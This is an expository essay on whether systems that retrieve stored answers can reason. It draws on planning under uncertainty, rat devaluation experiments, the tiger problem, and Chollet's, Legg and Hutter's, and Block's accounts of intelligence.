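# Uncertainty, planning and lookup: whether a system that retrieves its answers can reason

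## Stored answers, search and planning: the basic ideas

In artificial intelligence, and in much of psychology, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a robot, a rat in a maze or a person. An agent can find a good action in two ways. It can retrieve an answer that it or its designer stored earlier, or it can work the answer out from what it knows about the consequences of its actions. If two agents give the same good answers, one by retrieving them and the other by working them out, does the difference matter?

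Psychologists have long asked whether animals that retrieve stored answers can reason, and programmers have asked the same about chess machines. The question now comes up most often about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text of their own. People who debate it tend to treat three claims as one: that intelligence requires planning and coping with uncertainty, that looking up an answer is not reasoning, and that language models are lookup systems. One can accept any of these without the others. For instance, someone can consistently hold that lookup is not reasoning and that language models do much more than look things up.

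Square roots illustrate the difference between retrieving an answer and working it out. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) compare a table of square roots with a program of a few lines. The table lists each number with its root, such as 1.5 with 1.224744871391589. The program starts from the guess z = 1 and keeps replacing z with z − (z² − x)/(2z) until z² is close enough to x. For x = 1.5, the guesses are 1, 1.25, 1.225 and 1.2247449, and the last matches the table to seven decimal places. Someone who sees only the displayed answer cannot tell which method produced it. But a table that goes up in steps of 0.1 has no entry for 1.55, while the program can find its root with the same loop.

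### The terms, in one small game

In a simple two-step game, an agent first goes Left or Right. Left leads to a fork where the outcome is 3 or 5 points, and Right leads to a fork where it is 0 or 9.

A *state* is the agent's situation, including everything that affects what can happen next. Here the states that matter are the start and the two forks. An *action* is an option available in a state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *value* of a state, or of an action taken in it, is the average result from that point on, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

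The agent's best first choice depends on who makes the second. The opponent in this table wants the agent's score to be as low as possible.

| Who makes the second choice | Value of Left | Value of Right | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 5 | 9 | Right |
| An opponent | 3 | 0 | Left |
| A fair coin | 4 | 4.5 | Right |

The three rows differ only in p, the probability that the second choice yields the larger number. It is 0 when a perfect opponent makes that choice, 1/2 when a coin does, and 1 when the agent does. Left is worth 3 + 2p and Right is worth 9p, so Right is better once p passes 3/7, or about 0.43. The agent should therefore gamble on Right against an opponent who blunders more than three times in seven, even though Left is the safe answer against perfect play.

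The better move in the coin's row also depends on the standard used to judge plans. *Sequential Decision Theory*, a chapter of Steven LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms*, distinguishes plans that must work whatever happens from plans that do best on average over many repetitions. Right scores half a point more on average, but it scores zero half the time, while Left never scores less than 3. An agent that plays only once and must avoid a zero has a decent reason to go Left.

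*Search* means generating possible sequences of future actions and comparing their outcomes before choosing. Each row of the table above came from a small search that followed all four paths to their ends and then worked backwards to the start. *Planning* is the wider term, and means choosing present actions by working out what they lead to, whether by explicit search or by some other computation. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning more narrowly, as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and picking the one with the highest expected value. That definition is close to search, and would exclude a system that computed the same choice without running through the alternatives one by one. The wider definition includes such a system, which matters for neural networks.

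A *lookup table* pairs each possible input with a stored answer, so answering only requires finding the entry. In the version of the game where the agent makes both choices, a complete table has three entries: at the start, go Right; at the left fork, take the 5; at the right fork, take the 9. A table can also store values instead of actions. The agent then compares a few stored numbers and chooses the action with the largest.

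Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for a chess-playing agent would need about 35 to the power 100 entries, a number with 155 digits. They add that the designer would need a very long time to fill it in, that an agent would take forever to learn the entries for itself, and that an agent with everything built in would be lost if its environment changed unexpectedly. They raise these engineering objections because they think a critic has to explain what an agent that reasons can do better, not just declare that a table "can't be intelligent". Philosophers who imagine a giant table of conversations are making a different argument, since they set aside the problem of size.

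Neural networks are hard to classify as either tables or searches. A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic operations, and training sets the numbers they use. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. It has a fixed number of steps, so an easy position and a hard one get the same amount of computation. A network that plays the Left/Right game would take a description of the state and output a probability for each action. This description doesn't settle whether the arithmetic in between amounts to retrieval, planning or a mixture, so finding out requires evidence from the particular network.

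### When the game changes

Suppose the agent makes both choices, and somebody has solved the game and stored the solution in the three-entry table. An agent that follows the table makes the same moves as one that plans, so their play doesn't distinguish them. If the 9 then changes to a 1, the table's entry for the start is still Right, so the agent that follows it goes Right and earns 1. The agent that plans, if its model of the game includes the change, calculates that Right is now worth 1 and Left is worth 5, so it goes Left and earns 5.

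A change to the game distinguishes the planner from the table only if the planner knows about the change and the change alters the best answer. A planner with an outdated picture of the game would also go Right. If the table had held the solution for the game against an opponent, its entry would have been Left, which is still correct after the 9 becomes a 1. A tester who tried only that version would see the table answer correctly and could mistake this for an ability to handle new situations. To separate stored answers from planning, the tester has to work out in advance where the two will disagree.

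An agent that relies on stored answers can still correct them. Kool et al. (2018) describe a strategy of this kind, which researchers call model-free, in which the agent keeps values in a table or something that approximates one, retrieves them quickly, and corrects them gradually from experience. For example, the agent might move each stored number halfway towards the newest estimate. On the first trip after the change, it goes Right, collects 1 point, and lowers the stored value of the winning option at the right fork from 9 to 5. The stored value of going Right at the start is still 9, because the agent updated it from the old fork value before reaching the fork. That starting value falls to 7 on the second trip and to 5 on the third, when it equals the value of Left. By then the agent has collected 1 point on each of three trips, whereas a planner with up-to-date knowledge would have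 collected 5 on each.

Rats show both patterns. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, review experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then enter a food tray for a pellet. The experimenters then made the pellets unattractive, either by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the pellets with illness. When they gave the rats the lever again, they delivered no food, so the rats could not learn from new outcomes. Rats with moderate training pressed much less, while rats with extensive training kept pressing. Daw and colleagues interpret the moderately trained rats as searching a small tree (the lever leads to a pellet, and pellets are now bad) and the heavily trained rats as acting on a stored value that was no longer connected to the pellet. Rats that had learned two actions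 for two different foods stayed sensitive to the change even after long training, so the amount of training alone does not determine which method a rat uses.

Storing answers can be sensible, because retrieving a value is fast and takes little computation. Searching a deep tree takes time and memory, and each further step is another chance of error. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain runs both systems and uses whichever gives the less uncertain estimate at the moment. The two can also combine within a single decision. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, study a scheme called plan-until-habit, in which the agent searches to a limited depth and uses stored values beyond that. In the Left/Right game, such an agent might look one step ahead and compare remembered values for the two forks, 5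 and 9. Although it searches, it still chooses wrongly when the 9 becomes a 1, because its search stops at the forks and it relies on the outdated value stored there.

Behaviour is therefore a fallible clue to what goes on inside. Experimenters have used another two-step game to tell planners from users of stored values. In it, people make two choices in a row, and chance partly decides where the first one leads. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that several later studies dispute the inference, because sophisticated learning without a model can look like planning in this game, and planning from mistaken assumptions can look like stored habit. The forum post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argues more generally that no finite record of questions and answers can prove that a closed box computes, since some table would reproduce the whole record. Knowing the size of the program inside can help, because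 a table needs an entry for every input, while a program that computes the function has a fixed length. If the box is too small to hold the entries, it does not contain the full table. This doesn't show that the box plans, since a program that answers "Right" to everything is also tiny and does no planning.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

People who connect intelligence with uncertainty can mean at least four different things by "uncertainty", and what helps with one may be useless for another.

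One kind of uncertainty is chance. The coin at the fork has not landed yet, and the agent knows the odds but cannot find out the result in advance by looking or thinking. It can only weigh the possible outcomes, so a choice can be right and still turn out badly. In an example from Russell and Norvig, a man makes a rational decision to cross a quiet street to greet a friend, and a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and crushes him.

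With hidden state, the facts are already fixed but the agent cannot see them. Suppose the agent makes the second choice again, but the points are now under two identical cups. Going Right is worth 4.5 instead of 9, because the agent has to guess, and Left is worth 4. These values are the same as in the coin example, but here the agent can benefit from looking first. If it may look under a cup before choosing, Right is worth 9 again, so the look is worth up to 4.5 points. Researchers call this condition *partial observability*. It gives value to actions that gather information, such as looking both ways before stepping into the road.

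The agent may not know the rules themselves. For example, the coin at the right-hand fork may be biased in a direction the agent hasn't been told. Looking at the current game won't reveal the bias, so the agent has to go Right a number of times and count the outcomes, which earns it less reward if the coin turns out to be a bad one. Daw and colleagues reserve "uncertainty" for this kind of ignorance of the true values, such as not knowing the odds, and use "risk" for random payoffs, even if the agent knows the probabilities.

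Last, an agent may know the rules, see everything and face no randomness, yet still be unable to work out the consequences far enough ahead. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that K options at each of N steps give K to the power N possible sequences. That is four in the Left/Right game, and ten billion with ten options and ten steps. Further observation doesn't help, because the agent already has all the facts. It can do better with more computation or with good shortcuts, including stored ones.

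Chess contains only this last kind of uncertainty, together with the opponent's choice. It has no dice, unlike backgammon, and no hidden information, unlike poker, and its rules are the same in every game. If the agent assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply, as in the opponent's row of the table, each position has a definite value, and the agent is uncertain of it only because there are too many lines to work through. A fallible opponent brings back something like the p of the earlier calculation.

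This limits what we can learn from chess. A program that plays superbly can cope with an adversary and with too many consequences to work through, whether by search, stored knowledge or a mixture of the two. But chess does not require it to weigh unavoidable chance, give something up to learn a hidden fact, or discover the rules by experiment. Success at chess is therefore weak evidence that a system would do any of those things well, and failure at them would not make its chess less impressive.

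## The view that intelligence is planning and acting under uncertainty

In the 1970s many researchers thought that a machine would have to reason much as people do to play chess at the highest level, since people need planning, learning and judgement to play it well. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but building it had taught its makers little beyond how to make a chess computer. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, takes this as a warning about what AI researchers measure. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability for many other things. Chess skill is therefore fair evidence of intelligence in a person, but much weaker evidence in a machine whose builders supplied the skill directly.

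### Skill that builders can buy

Chollet, who worked at Google when he wrote the paper, says that builders can "buy" skill in two ways. They can write the solution into the program, in which case the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. Or they can supply examples until every situation the system will encounter is close to one of them.

His extreme case of the second method is a hash table (a data store built for fast lookup) that responds to a new input by retrieving the entry for the most similar earlier one. If someone fills it densely enough with situations and good responses, it will master any video game for which they can generate unlimited examples. It handles small variations, because a slightly different situation still retrieves a suitable response. Adding entries raises its score but doesn't widen the range of variation it can handle.

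Chollet thinks that some well-known game-playing programs were not very different. OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the team video game Dota 2, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI opened it to the public, within days players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. The more skill it gains from a given amount of starting knowledge and experience, the more intelligent it is. In his formula, each task contributes roughly this amount:

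value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the useful knowledge the system has before training, and *experience* is the useful new information it receives during training. *Generalisation difficulty* measures how far the task goes beyond what the training required. Chollet then averages over possible courses of training, counting those that fail as zero, and over a chosen range of tasks.

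To put numbers on these quantities, he uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Suppose the shortest program that plays some game well enough is 1,000 bits long, and two systems learn to play it equally well. The first system's starting code contains 200 of those bits and its training supplies 300 more, so its priors are 0.2 and its experience is 0.3. If the remaining 500 bits are not in the starting code or in the simplest program that would have passed the training, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The second system starts with 600 of the bits and receives 300 in training, which leaves 100, so its score is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. The first system scores nine times as high for the same skill, and a system that started with the whole solution would score zero.

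Chollet's formula doesn't penalise memory as such. In one of his examples, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. The shortest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are true. The learner then meets a third point at −0.1, which the rule labels "false" but is actually "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that looked useless in the past. The example is relevant to critics of lookup who cite his definition, because the program that looks up its answer generalises better than the short rule.

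Chollet built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test for this kind of efficiency. He has since written on social media, mainly in criticism of language models, that general intelligence exists so that an agent can cope with what is new and uncertain. He argues that a system that could prepare for everything would never need intelligence, but that the world keeps changing and nobody can prepare for all of it.

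The mathematics is the weakest part of Chollet's proposal. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Suppose generalisation difficulty, which is a ratio of two such lengths, is 1/100 in one language. In another language, both lengths might be a million bits greater, and the ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, so the same task goes from nearly the lowest difficulty to nearly the highest. Fixing one language in advance would help, but no program can compute these lengths, even to within a fixed error. Gurevich accepts that acquiring skill efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one either. His formula is more useful as a list of things an experimenter has to control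 for than as something to calculate.

### A score over every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a broader measure twelve years earlier, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They noticed that many of the definitions stress learning and adaptation. Both would be pointless if the agent knew its environment completely, so uncertainty is already part of the idea.

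Their formal version has an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and so on. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. Dice, hidden cards and unknown rules all fit this description. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

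Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

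There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. The data don't rule this formula out, but people who answer 10 seem to be doing something intelligent, and the weights give higher scores to agents that also favour the simpler pattern.

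*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds the one-sentence definition similar to many others that relate intelligence to performance in decision-making, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter themselves admit that the ranking of agents can depend on which computer runs the programs, and that nobody can calculate the score exactly.

The score is still useful for comparing simple imaginary agents. Deep Blue scores very badly. Chess has a small weight because its description is long, and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. This learner takes the action with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. On their measure, a machine that looks up its own statistics is more intelligent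 than one that searches millions of chess positions, because the learner can improve in almost any environment.

Planning raises the score too. In another of their environments, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. In cycle k it can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb for no reward and then slide down in the next cycle for a much larger one. Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times the reward of resting for two cycles. The crude learner chooses actions by the next reward alone, so it stays at the bottom except when it climbs by accident. An agent that adds its estimates of the next two rewards will climb.

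An ideal agent called AIXI is at the top of the scale. It considers every environment that fits its history, weights each by its simplicity, works through all the possible futures in each, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI plans under uncertainty with no limit on computation, and no real computer could run it.

### Where the definitions disagree

Pei Wang, an AI researcher, thinks that limited knowledge and resources are essential to intelligence. His 1995 definition, which Legg and Hutter quote, describes intelligence as an information-processing agent's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". By insufficient he means that the agent has finite capacity, that new tasks may arrive at any time and need an answer by a deadline, and that their content is not restricted in advance. An agent with enough knowledge and time for every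 task could simply run the right procedure.

Legg and Hutter call it "superfluous, or wrong" to include resource limits of this kind in a definition of intelligence. If every real agent has limited resources, the definition needn't say so. And if someone found a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

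Definitions of intelligence lead to different conclusions about an imaginary machine that holds a precomputed best answer for every situation that could arise. Legg and Hutter would call it extremely intelligent, since they say they do not care how an agent gets its results. Chollet's formula gives it a score close to zero, because its builders supplied all the skill. Wang's definition excludes it, because it never has to cope with a lack of knowledge.

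The other machine learns any new task from a handful of examples but needs unlimited computing time. It scores well on Legg and Hutter's measure and on Chollet's. Chollet's formula counts information but not computing time, although he mentions that computing time could be added. Wang would exclude this machine too.

The best standard depends on what someone wants to know. Someone who needs particular work done, and can check that the machine does it, has no reason to ask how it acquired the skill. Chollet's standard is better for predicting how the machine will do on work nobody has thought of yet, because it measures the ability to acquire new skills, which that work would require.

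None of these definitions requires planning. Legg and Hutter explicitly treat reasoning, planning and learning as capacities that may produce intelligence, and they leave room for others. Deep Blue planned its chess moves by search but does badly on both formulas. The claim that intelligence involves planning therefore needs a separate argument, and a small puzzle about a tiger provides one.

### Listening for the tiger

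Kaelbling et al. (1998) describe an agent facing two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent may also listen, which takes away 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and a new round begins. The agent knows all these numbers, so it is uncertain only about where the tiger is.

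If it opens a door at once, its expected score is (10 − 100)/2, or −45 points. If it first listens and hears the tiger on the left, it believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected score of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5 points, which is much better than −45 but still an expected loss.

A second report changes this if it agrees with the first. Two reports are both right with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and both wrong with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. They therefore agree 74.5% of the time, and when they agree, they are right about 97% of the time (0.7225/0.745).

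| What the agent has heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Average result of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | −45 |
| Tiger on the left, once | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Tiger on the left, twice | 0.97 | +6.7 |

Listening is valuable only because it lets an agent choose better later, since it doesn't move the tiger or open a door. The agent therefore has to think about that later choice to see why listening is worth losing a point.

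This is clearer if the rules also let the agent walk away with nothing. Listening only once then wastes a point, because opening a door afterward would still lose 6.5 points on average, so the agent would walk away. Listening twice uses 2 points. The two results agree 74.5% of the time, and the agent then opens a door for an average gain of 6.7 points. Otherwise it walks away. After subtracting the 2 points for listening, this plan gains about 3 points on average. The first listen is worthwhile only as part of a plan that includes the second, so an agent that judged each listen by whether it improved the very next decision would never start listening.

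Kaelbling et al. found that in the original problem, an agent with exactly two actions left should always listen first, however sure it already is of where the tiger is. If it opened a door first, the tiger would move, and the agent would have to take its last action without knowing anything about where the tiger was. It does better to listen first and open a door with its last action. With four actions left, opening a door at once is sometimes best.

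When the game goes on indefinitely and later rewards count for a little less, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. Waiting for a lead of three would make the agent surer and raise its average gain per door from 4.0 points to about 5.2, after subtracting the points lost by listening. But it would also raise the average number of listens per door from 2.7 to 4.2, so over a long run the agent would earn 0.98 points per action instead of 1.08. A good plan therefore stops gathering information when the agent could gain more by using the time for something else.

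### A model of the world

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an animal may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. The model would let it plan by trying out alternatives, rejecting the bad ones and preparing for events before they happened. In his account, the animal translates something in the world into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the results back into action, as an engineer does when calculating whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it.

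A model is most valuable when mistakes carry large penalties. Without one, an agent at the two doors would have to open the wrong door several times, losing 100 points each time, before its stored values favoured listening. An agent that knows the rules can work out the right policy before its first move.

Craik had little direct evidence that animals do this. Later psychologists tested for it using *outcome devaluation*, the procedure in the rat experiments that Daw and colleagues reviewed. After an animal had learned to work for a food, they made the food less appealing and checked whether the animal immediately worked less. It should do so if it uses a model in which the action leads to that food.

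Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment of this type in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and, during the same training, gave them another kind regardless of what they did. Then, with the lever unavailable, the rats ate pellets and received injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Some rats learned to dislike the pellet they had worked for, and the others learned to dislike the free one. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever but gave no food, to rule out new learning.

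The rats that had learned to dislike the pellet they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others. The comparison group rules out some simpler explanations, because both groups had been ill, had learned to dislike a food, and had eaten both foods in the same box. They differed in whether the food they disliked was the one the lever had produced. The rats must have kept some record of which action led to which food and combined it with what they had since learned about the food.

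This is strong evidence against a store that holds only a value for each action. It is weaker evidence for the kind of planning the tiger problem needs, because the rats had to look only one step ahead. Animals don't always do even that, since the heavily trained rats in Daw and colleagues' review kept pressing. Still, Craik's idea passed a test it could have failed, in an animal that presumably doesn't work with written symbols.

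### A plan stored in five rows

The tiger problem also provides a good argument against the view. Once somebody has worked out the best policy, the agent can follow it without calculating a single probability. Kaelbling et al. show that the policy fits in what engineers call a finite-state controller, a short list of states with an action for each and a rule for moving between them. For an agent that starts each round knowing nothing, five states are enough:

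| State | Action | Next state if the tiger is heard on the left | Next state if the tiger is heard on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Listen | Left leads by one | Right leads by one |
| Left leads by one | Listen | Left leads by two | Even |
| Right leads by one | Listen | Even | Right leads by two |
| Left leads by two | Open the right-hand door | Even | Even |
| Right leads by two | Open the left-hand door | Even | Even |

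The last two rows return to "Even" whatever the agent hears, because the tiger has moved. An agent that follows this table only looks up entries and remembers which row it is in. It still gathers information when that is worthwhile, revises its estimate when reports conflict, and acts when the odds are good enough. This is the best possible behaviour under uncertainty.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1996), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, an earlier version of the same work, claim only that such a controller can be extracted "in some cases". For some problems the method never produces a finite description, and an approximation has to be used instead. The size of the best controller also can't be predicted from the size of the problem. But someone defending the planning view shouldn't rely on these limits, since many useful problems will have policies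 small enough to store.

One reply is that the planning took place earlier. A plan for four actions in the tiger problem has to name an action for each of 15 possible histories, and with three actions to choose from there are 3 to the power 15 such plans, or more than 14 million. An algorithm found the good ones, and the table records the result. Chollet similarly distinguishes the process that produces a skill from the skill itself, and he credits only the process with intelligence. The earlier planning explains where the five-row table came from, but it doesn't show that the agent at the doors is missing anything, since no planner could do better there.

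A better reply is to change the problem. Suppose the doors become thicker, and listening is now right only 65% of the time. The stored controller still opens a door when one side leads by two, but the probability that the leading side is correct is now 0.78 instead of 0.97, and the agent loses an average of 14.7 points per door opened. Kaelbling et al. calculate that it should now wait for a lead of five, which takes a larger controller. A planner given the new accuracy can work this out, but the five-row table cannot.

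Lookup can handle uncertainty that somebody has described in advance, but it fails in situations the description doesn't cover. This is why Chollet pairs uncertainty with novelty, though his argument depends more on novelty.

Planners also have trouble with novelty, like the one with an outdated model of the Left/Right game. An agent that still believes listening is 85% reliable will make the same mistake as the table, however often it recalculates. It has to notice that something is wrong, for example because it now meets the tiger behind 22% of the doors it opens instead of 3%, then revise its model and plan again. Learning the new rules is a separate ability from planning with them, and an agent in a changed world needs both.

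A defender of lookup can also reply that a builder who expects the doors to vary can store a controller for each level of reliability, along with a rule for switching between them when the tiger turns up too often. The thicker doors are then no longer novel to that system. In principle, the builder can do the same for any change that somebody thinks of beforehand. Whether a situation is novel therefore depends on what the system contains, so an outsider may be unable to tell. Evolution and school also prepare people for a good deal. The view is easiest to defend as a claim of degree, that a system is more intelligent the further it can go beyond what it was prepared for.

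### Robots that do not plan

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also criticised the emphasis on planning. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he complained that AI researchers had concentrated on reasoning with symbols and neglected perception and movement, which took far longer to evolve. Elephants cope with difficult and changeable lives without playing chess. Brooks thought a robot could also behave competently without a central model of the world or a plan, if it had layers of simple behaviours that each linked sensors to movements. He said the world was its own best model, and that a robot could consult it by looking.

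His group's robot Herbert wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans. One behaviour drove it towards anything that looked like a can. Another monitored the wheels and started the arm moving when they stopped. The fingers closed whenever something broke a beam of light between them, and once they had closed on something the arm pulled back. No part of the robot ever signalled to another that it had found a can. This made Herbert more flexible than a robot with a rigid plan. If somebody handed it a can, it would grip the can and carry on, because nothing in its control system specified how a can should arrive.

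Herbert coped with a lot of uncertainty, since it started without knowing where the desks, people or cans would be. A defender of planning has to concede that much competent behaviour is like this. When an agent's senses supply what it needs when it needs it, a model of the world adds work and may be out of date. So good performance in a messy environment is poor evidence of planning, even when it looks purposeful.

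The concession does not cover cases where an agent cannot sense the relevant facts, because a purely reactive system cannot store them. At the two doors, the present scene is the same before the first listen and after the second, but the right action is different. The agent therefore needs some memory of what it has heard, even if that is only the current row of a table. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment faced the same lever as before and could not see or smell a pellet, but they behaved differently because of something they had learned elsewhere.

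Brooks's own laboratory ran into this limit. Another of its robots, Toto, built by Maja Matarić, had to return on request to places it had visited, which it couldn't do just by reacting to what was in front of it. Matarić gave it a map made of the landmarks it had passed, each with its own small process. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark through its neighbours to the robot's current position, and the robot used the signal to decide which way to go. This was planning in Craik's sense, because the direction came from a stored model and a new goal together, even though no central program drew up a list of routes.

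## The view that looking up answers is not reasoning

An agent that follows the five-row table for the tiger problem does as well as any planner could, but only in a world with two doors. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar table for conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It would supply sensible replies on any subject for an hour, but he argued that a machine using it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". McDermott sets out to refute this argument in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), but admits that almost everyone who hears it agrees with it.

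### Every sensible conversation on tape

The argument is against an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. In 1950 he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. One problem is that judges can be gullible. ELIZA, a short program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Another problem is that a single conversation shows only a sample of what a system would say.

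Block therefore strengthened the idea before attacking it. In his version, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Whether a system qualifies no longer depends on the judge or the questions asked. But the definition would fail if a system could have this capacity without any intelligence.

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. In Block's example, a large, clever and well-funded team lists all the conversations in which one party's remarks make sense throughout. To keep those remarks consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the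 judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

The table can even handle requests that seem to need learning. Suppose the judge spends ten minutes explaining a card game she has just invented. The team had to provide for this, so some of the conversations on the tape begin with that explanation and continue with Aunt Bertha playing sensibly. Changing the rules revealed that the answers were stored in the Left/Right game and at the thicker doors, but this table has no gaps within the hour it covers.

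Yet the programmers thought of every good remark the machine makes. If it produces a clever pun, they may credit the colleague who thought of it, since the machine only matched one string of letters with another. Block concludes that the capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

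Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and the AI pioneer John McCarthy had briefly made the same point in 1956. They wrote that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing's definition but would not "reflect our usual intuitive concept of thinking" (quoted in Shieber, 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*).

Block's psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing is too poor to count as intelligent. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work on quite different principles from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. So his doctrine doesn't support the claim that a system can't be reasoning because it doesn't reason as people do.

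He anticipates the complaint that he has simply added a condition to the meaning of "intelligent", and replies with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, using each one's moves as his own against the other. Spectators take him for a genius until they learn his method. They then change their minds about Jones without changing what they mean by "intelligent", because people already accept that a good performance can be misleading.

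Block is less helpful about what the machine lacks. He says that its processing isn't rich enough, suggests that the missing richness may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more. He compares himself to someone who refutes a definition of life by pointing out that it makes paper clips alive, which doesn't require a theory of life. His answer is enough for a refutation, but it gives no way to classify systems between the tape and a person, which include all the ones people actually argue about.

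### How big the table would be

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible texts of 100 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a lookup table that used one atom per entry would need all of them just to cover the possible texts of 20 words.

Most of those texts are gibberish, which Block's own estimate leaves out. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, guesses that 10^15 of them make sense, and assumes that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations. He also describes a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each remark, so that the conversations form a tree that branches only when the judge speaks. If half the sentences are the judge's, this reduces the total to 10^750, but the machine is no easier to build.

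McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, with some limits on invented words and punctuation, and finds about 10^367 possible messages per turn. He puts the tree for an interview of 50 turns at about 10^17,500 entries. (Multiplying out his figures actually gives 10^18,350, but nothing in the argument depends on the missing 850 zeros.)

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque imagines a person who cannot add, in a room with a book. The person is given a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. One possible book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter matching the first number on the list, then to the section matching the second, and after twenty such steps finds the sum printed on the page. This works every time without the person ever learning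 to add, but the book has 10^200 pages.

The instructions for ordinary column addition fit on one page, which lists the sums of single digits and explains how to carry. The person now has to do a couple of hundred small additions for each list, but the same page also works for thirty numbers, or for numbers with twelve digits. Someone who has mastered it knows how to add. Levesque is arguing against John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following a rule book. Levesque concludes that even the behaviour in the summing room is too complex for anyone to produce without the appropriate mental qualities. That conclusion holds only for books that could exist, since the impossible book would produce the same behaviour without those qualities.

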